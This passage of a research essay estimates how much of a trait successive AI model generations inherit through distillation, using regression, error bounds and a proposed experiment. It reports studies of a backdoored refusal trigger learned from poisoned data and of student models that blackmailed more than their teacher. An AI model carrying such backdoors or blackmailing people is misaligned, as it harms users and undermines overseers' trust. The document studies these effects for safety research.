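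The probe gives smoother data than the behavioral score but can't replace it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* found that students' internal representations of unrelated images moved toward a trait to a similar degree whether their teachers loved it, hated it or were merely thinking about it. An internal score can therefore show that something about owls has passed to the student without showing that the student prefers them.

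### What a parent-offspring regression would need

Geneticists estimate inheritance by plotting each child's height, for example, against the average height of the two parents across many families and fitting a straight line. A slope of 0.8 means that children whose parents are 10 centimeters taller than average are about 8 centimeters taller than average. If relatives resemble one another only because of their genes, the slope estimates heritability, roughly the share of variation that parents pass on genetically.

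A model usually has one main parent, so the line is simpler:

child's score = a + r × parent's score + noise

The slope r is the retention ratio, and the baseline is a/(1 − r). This approach is attractive for commercial releases because it doesn't need an untreated version of each parent. But the parents must differ in the trait, their children must go through the same kind of training, and researchers must know which parent each child came from.

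König and colleagues provide enough data for a small example, with six teacher-student pairs for each base model. A line fitted to the Qwen pairs has a slope of 0.53, and one fitted to the Llama pairs has a slope of 0.30. The correlations between teacher and student scores are almost the same, at 0.96 for Qwen and 0.94 for Llama. A straight line doesn't show Llama's threshold. For a teacher that gave 45% unsafe answers, the Llama line predicts 12% for the student, but the student gave 5%.

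The precision of the slope depends on the number of pairs and on how much the parents differ:

standard error of the slope ≈ scatter of the children around the line / (spread of the parents × √number of pairs)

If the children scatter by 10 points and the parents by 20, eight pairs give a standard error of about 0.18. Reducing it to 0.05 would take 100 pairs.

Errors in measuring the parents also lower the estimated slope. With 60 independent answers per model, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 6.5 points. If the parents' true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, this noise makes a true slope of 0.9 look like 0.63.

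### How shared causes bias the slope

Human families share homes and diets as well as genes, and successive models share data suppliers, raters and guidelines. If a company's guidelines raise a trait in both parent and child, the slope combines copying with the effect of the guidelines:

measured slope = r + c × (share of the parents' variation due to guidelines)

Here c is the direct effect of the guidelines on the child, relative to their effect on the parent. If the true retention ratio r is 0.3, c is 0.6 and guidelines account for half the variation between parents, the measured slope is 0.6, twice the true ratio. Measuring more pairs would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it. A filter in front of several versions, which Weidener and colleagues suspect in Anthropic's case, could inflate the slope in the same way without any training.

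A cause that affects every child equally raises the whole line without making it steeper. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) reports an experiment whose training data included 150 examples of a backdoor, which made a model refuse when a trigger appeared at the end of a prompt. Selectivity measures how specifically the trigger causes the refusal. Three Llama students all had selectivity scores close to 0.91, although their teachers' scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.61. Llama students trained on the same examples with no teacher scored 0.886.

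Dividing the students' scores by their teachers' would give ratios between 1.5 and 10, but a line through the three pairs would be nearly flat, which correctly suggests that the students, like their teachers, learned the backdoor from the data. The same examples had little effect on Qwen students without a teacher. These students refused on the trigger about 10% of the time, compared with 62% for those trained on the teacher's text and 95% for those that also matched its probabilities.

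Animal geneticists separate the two influences by cross-fostering, in which one pair of parents raises another pair's young. Google DeepMind did something similar by changing the model that wrote the answers while keeping the student and the prompts fixed. Outsiders who compare releases cannot change which model wrote the answers.

A regression for several traits also has to allow for one trait in the parent affecting a different trait in the child. Zhao and Zhong measured the closest existing example, a table of 900 effects that required a separate teacher for each trait. To reveal the pattern, they also subtracted the average of each row and column, which removes shifts common to all students or all answers. A company with eight releases, each different from the last in many ways, has far too few models to estimate such a table.

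### Why eight releases are too few

An outsider might instead take a single lineage and regress each release on the one before it. For a series of n releases, the usual approximations are:

standard error ≈ √((1 − r²)/n)

bias ≈ −(1 + 3r)/n

With eight releases and a true ratio of 0.9, the standard error is about 0.15 and the bias about −0.46. The estimate would therefore tend to be around 0.44. Both formulas are most accurate for long series, so these figures are only rough.

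The bias arises because the analyst has to estimate the baseline from the same eight scores. Their average lies in the middle of them by construction, so scores above it tend to have lower neighbors and scores below it tend to have higher ones. This makes the trait seem to return to its baseline faster than it does.

The error greatly changes a forecast. After three more releases, a trait would retain 9% of its strength if the ratio were 0.44, but 73% if it were 0.9. The analyst could at least see that the estimate is imprecise, because the standard error calculated from an estimate of 0.44 is about 0.32. This gives a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 1.1, which excludes hardly any plausible value.

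Bringing both the bias and the standard error down to 0.05 would take about 75 releases. At six releases a year, that would take more than 12 years, and the developer would surely change its methods in that time. Combining many short lineages reduces the standard error but leaves a bias if each lineage's baseline comes from its own scores. A baseline from untreated control models helps more. If that baseline is known exactly, the approximate bias for eight releases falls from −0.46 to −0.23.

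### Shifts that add up

Even a good estimate of the ratio doesn't show how far a lineage could wander by chance. That also depends on the step correlation. If nothing pulls the trait back to its baseline and each generation shifts it by a random amount with a spread of 1, the spread after n generations is:

spread = √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two of the shifts. If the shifts are independent, the spread after ten generations is √10, or 3.2. If ρ is 0.3, it is √(10 + 90 × 0.3), or 6.1.

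The spread depends on how long the correlation lasts. If neighboring shifts have a correlation of 0.3 and shifts further apart are independent, the spread after ten generations is 3.9. The correlation could last if it comes from raters who always favor a certain tone, or be brief if it comes from a dataset that the developer uses for two versions and then drops.

A lower retention ratio reduces the effect because earlier shifts fade:

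| Retention ratio | Spread after ten independent shifts | Spread if each pair correlates at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 6.1 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

So the step correlation matters most for traits that successors copy faithfully. If a trait loses half its strength at every step, a developer could ignore the correlation without much harm.

Neither Vo and colleagues nor Roe and colleagues report a step correlation. The continual DPO chains don't show how strongly shifts would be correlated in an ordinary lineage, because their training rewarded movement in one direction.

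Calculating the correlation from published scores would be risky because measurement error alone can make successive changes negatively correlated. A score that is too high by chance makes the change before it look like a rise and the change after it look like a fall. If a trait never changed and all the variation came from the test, successive changes would have a correlation of −0.5. In the owl chains, each model's rate in a single lineage has a standard error of about 6 points, while the average fall per later generation was just under 4 points, so noise could easily hide real accumulation.

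### Traits too rare to appear in a test

If a model shows no cases of a trait in n independent trials, the highest rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is about 3/n. No cases in 1,000 trials is therefore compatible with a rate of about 0.3%, or 3,000 cases in a million similar requests. Vo and colleagues found no owls in 300 answers from their original model and, using a slightly more cautious method, put the limit at 1.3%.

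Repeated answers to the same prompt provide less information than this rule assumes. Weidener and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 refused in all 75 trials of requests that any model should refuse, which gives a lower limit of 95.1% for its refusal rate. But those trials were five repetitions of 15 prompts. If the five answers to a prompt would always agree, the trials amount to only 15 independent observations, and the lower limit is about 80%.

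Measuring how much of a rare trait passes on is even harder. Suppose a parent shows a flaw in 0.3% of answers and its successor shows it at the same rate. A test of 1,000 of the successor's answers would still find no cases about 5% of the time, giving a retention ratio of zero. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a successor that kept the full rate from one that kept half of it, a developer would need around 16,000 independent answers from each model.

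More trials don't help if the test leaves out the situations that produce the trait, as the tests with an empty system prompt did in the owl chains. For a rare and dangerous trait, prompts designed to bring it out may be more informative than thousands of ordinary ones, although the rate they produce will not match the rate in normal use.

### Copying mixed with repair

Developers also correct faults between versions, as OpenAI did with the goblins. If copying keeps a share r of a trait and a correction removes a share c of what remains, the observed ratio is r(1 − c). A ratio of 0.36 could come from copying 90% and then removing 60% of that, or from copying 36% with no correction.

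These two histories imply different things about traits the developer hasn't noticed. After three versions, a trait that gets the same correction each time would retain about 5% of its strength, while an unnoticed trait with the same copying rate would retain 73%. Developers mainly correct the traits they test, so a history of well-tested traits can make them too optimistic about untested ones.

A developer is most likely to correct a trait after an unusually bad score. Such scores are partly bad luck, so the next one will tend to be better even if the correction did nothing.

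An experiment can distinguish between what a student model copied from its teacher and what later correction changed by giving a control student the same correction. Tang and Yen did this after distillation. Preference optimization made the students avoid harm more often, but the student of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided it less than the student of the unaltered teacher. Supervised fine-tuning on safety data, another attempted correction, lowered harm avoidance. An analyst who assumed that it had helped would have misjudged how much of the trait the student had copied from its teacher.

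### Whether rough ranges are worth using

The best argument for using rough ranges is that some decisions don't require a precise number. Suppose a model has a flaw in 60% of relevant answers, its developer wants the rate below 1%, and the baseline is zero. Dilution alone would take three generations to reach that target with a ratio of 0.2, nine with 0.6, and 80 with 0.95. A developer who releases a new generation every few months shouldn't wait in any of these cases, so it can decide to fix the flaw directly without knowing the ratio.

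Ranges can also show which uncertainty matters. If a safety plan works at a ratio of 0.5 but fails at 0.95, the developer knows it needs to measure that ratio. A developer that declines to assign any number is still uncertain, and will often act as if the ratio were zero.

The best argument against such estimates is that the published ratios weren't sampled from any defined population. Researchers chose traits that were easy to implant and score, often used a teacher far more extreme than any commercial model, and mostly trained small models with LoRA. The range from −0.04 to 0.88 may therefore reflect the choices of a few research groups more than the likely behavior of the next commercial model, whose ratio could fall outside it. The Gemini students that blackmailed more often than their teacher already suggest a ratio above 1.

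Once a range is given, people will also compound it over several generations, which makes it less informative. Even if the ratio stays constant, a value between 0.2 and 0.9 per generation means that anything from almost none of the trait to 35% of it could remain after ten generations.

The objection rules out forecasts but doesn't affect the decision about the 60% flaw, because that decision was the same across the whole range. Rough ranges are therefore reasonable for testing whether a plan depends on the ratio. They should include 0 and values above 1, and nobody should present the middle of the range as a best estimate.

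### A study that could identify the numbers

A better estimate would require lineages in which researchers, rather than circumstances, decide which parent has which trait. One design would work as follows:

1. Researchers choose an open pretrained model with documented training data and fine-tune 100 founders from it. They give each founder a random strength of eight traits, including flattery, refusal, a belief about one topic and a harmless preference. Another 20 founders get the same kind of training without the traits.
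2. Each founder starts a chain of ten generations. Every generation uses new random seeds both for writing the data and for training on it.
3. Separate sets of chains pass on outputs, weights or judgments. Within each set, the predecessor supplies all, 30% or 5% of the new material, and human text and unrelated models supply the rest.
4. In half of the chains, chosen at random, generation five receives a fixed correction whatever its scores are.
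5. Every model answers the same prompts under the same two system prompts, and the same version of the judge scores the answers. The researchers retest the original model alongside each generation to detect changes in the judge.

Random assignment keeps the founders' traits from being linked to a shared cause such as a company's guidelines. The untreated chains provide the baseline, which reduces the bias from short series. Applying the correction at a random generation would be better than at a fixed one, but would require more chains.

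With 100 chains and the scatter assumed earlier, the standard error of the retention ratio would be about 0.05 at each step, small enough to show whether the ratio changes along the chain. The standard error of the correlation between neighboring shifts would be about 0.03. Measurement error creates a false correlation between these shifts, which the researchers should remove by scoring each model on two separate halves of the prompts and comparing a shift measured on one half with the next shift measured on the other.

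Adding models is more useful here than adding prompts. Weidener and colleagues estimated that the odds of a refusal were 21 times as high through Anthropic's service as through other providers. The 95% interval was 14.6 to 30.3 when they allowed for repeated prompts, but 5.7 to 77.6 when they allowed for repeated answers from the same model. Having only 18 models limited what they could conclude about providers, and more prompts would not have changed that.

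The mixed data matter because a real model learns from many sources, which have often learned from one another. Vo and colleagues describe this as a graph rather than a chain and leave open whether mixing dilutes, interferes with or reinforces a trait. A trait might disappear when the predecessor supplies 5% of the data, or an unrelated model with the same trait might reintroduce it.

To measure shared errors, the researchers would also have each model answer several thousand questions with known answers. They would compare the overlap in errors between parent and child with the overlap in pairs of similar accuracy from different chains. Models in different chains share a base model and much of their human data but have no common parent after the founders' training. Any extra overlap between parent and child would therefore estimate inherited error better than a comparison between companies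 would.

Researchers in such a study would know each model's ancestry, so they could also test methods for tracing the ancestry of released models. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) found that students reproduce their true teacher's characteristic part-of-speech sequences more than those of other candidates. Researchers could check whether these sequences still identify the right parent after ten generations, or when that parent supplied only 5% of the data.

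The full design would need 1,200 models for each combination of route and data mix, or 10,800 in all. Vo and colleagues completed all their runs on a single rented GPU, so a well-funded academic group could realistically run one combination with a small model. The results would apply to that model and training recipe. Only a developer could repeat the design with its own pipeline, where it already knows which earlier models contributed data, weights or judgments.

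Before looking at the final results, the researchers should fit their curves to the first five generations of half the untreated and uncorrected chains, then use those curves to forecast generation ten in the other half. If a constant ratio predicts poorly, they should publish the whole curve rather than an average ratio.
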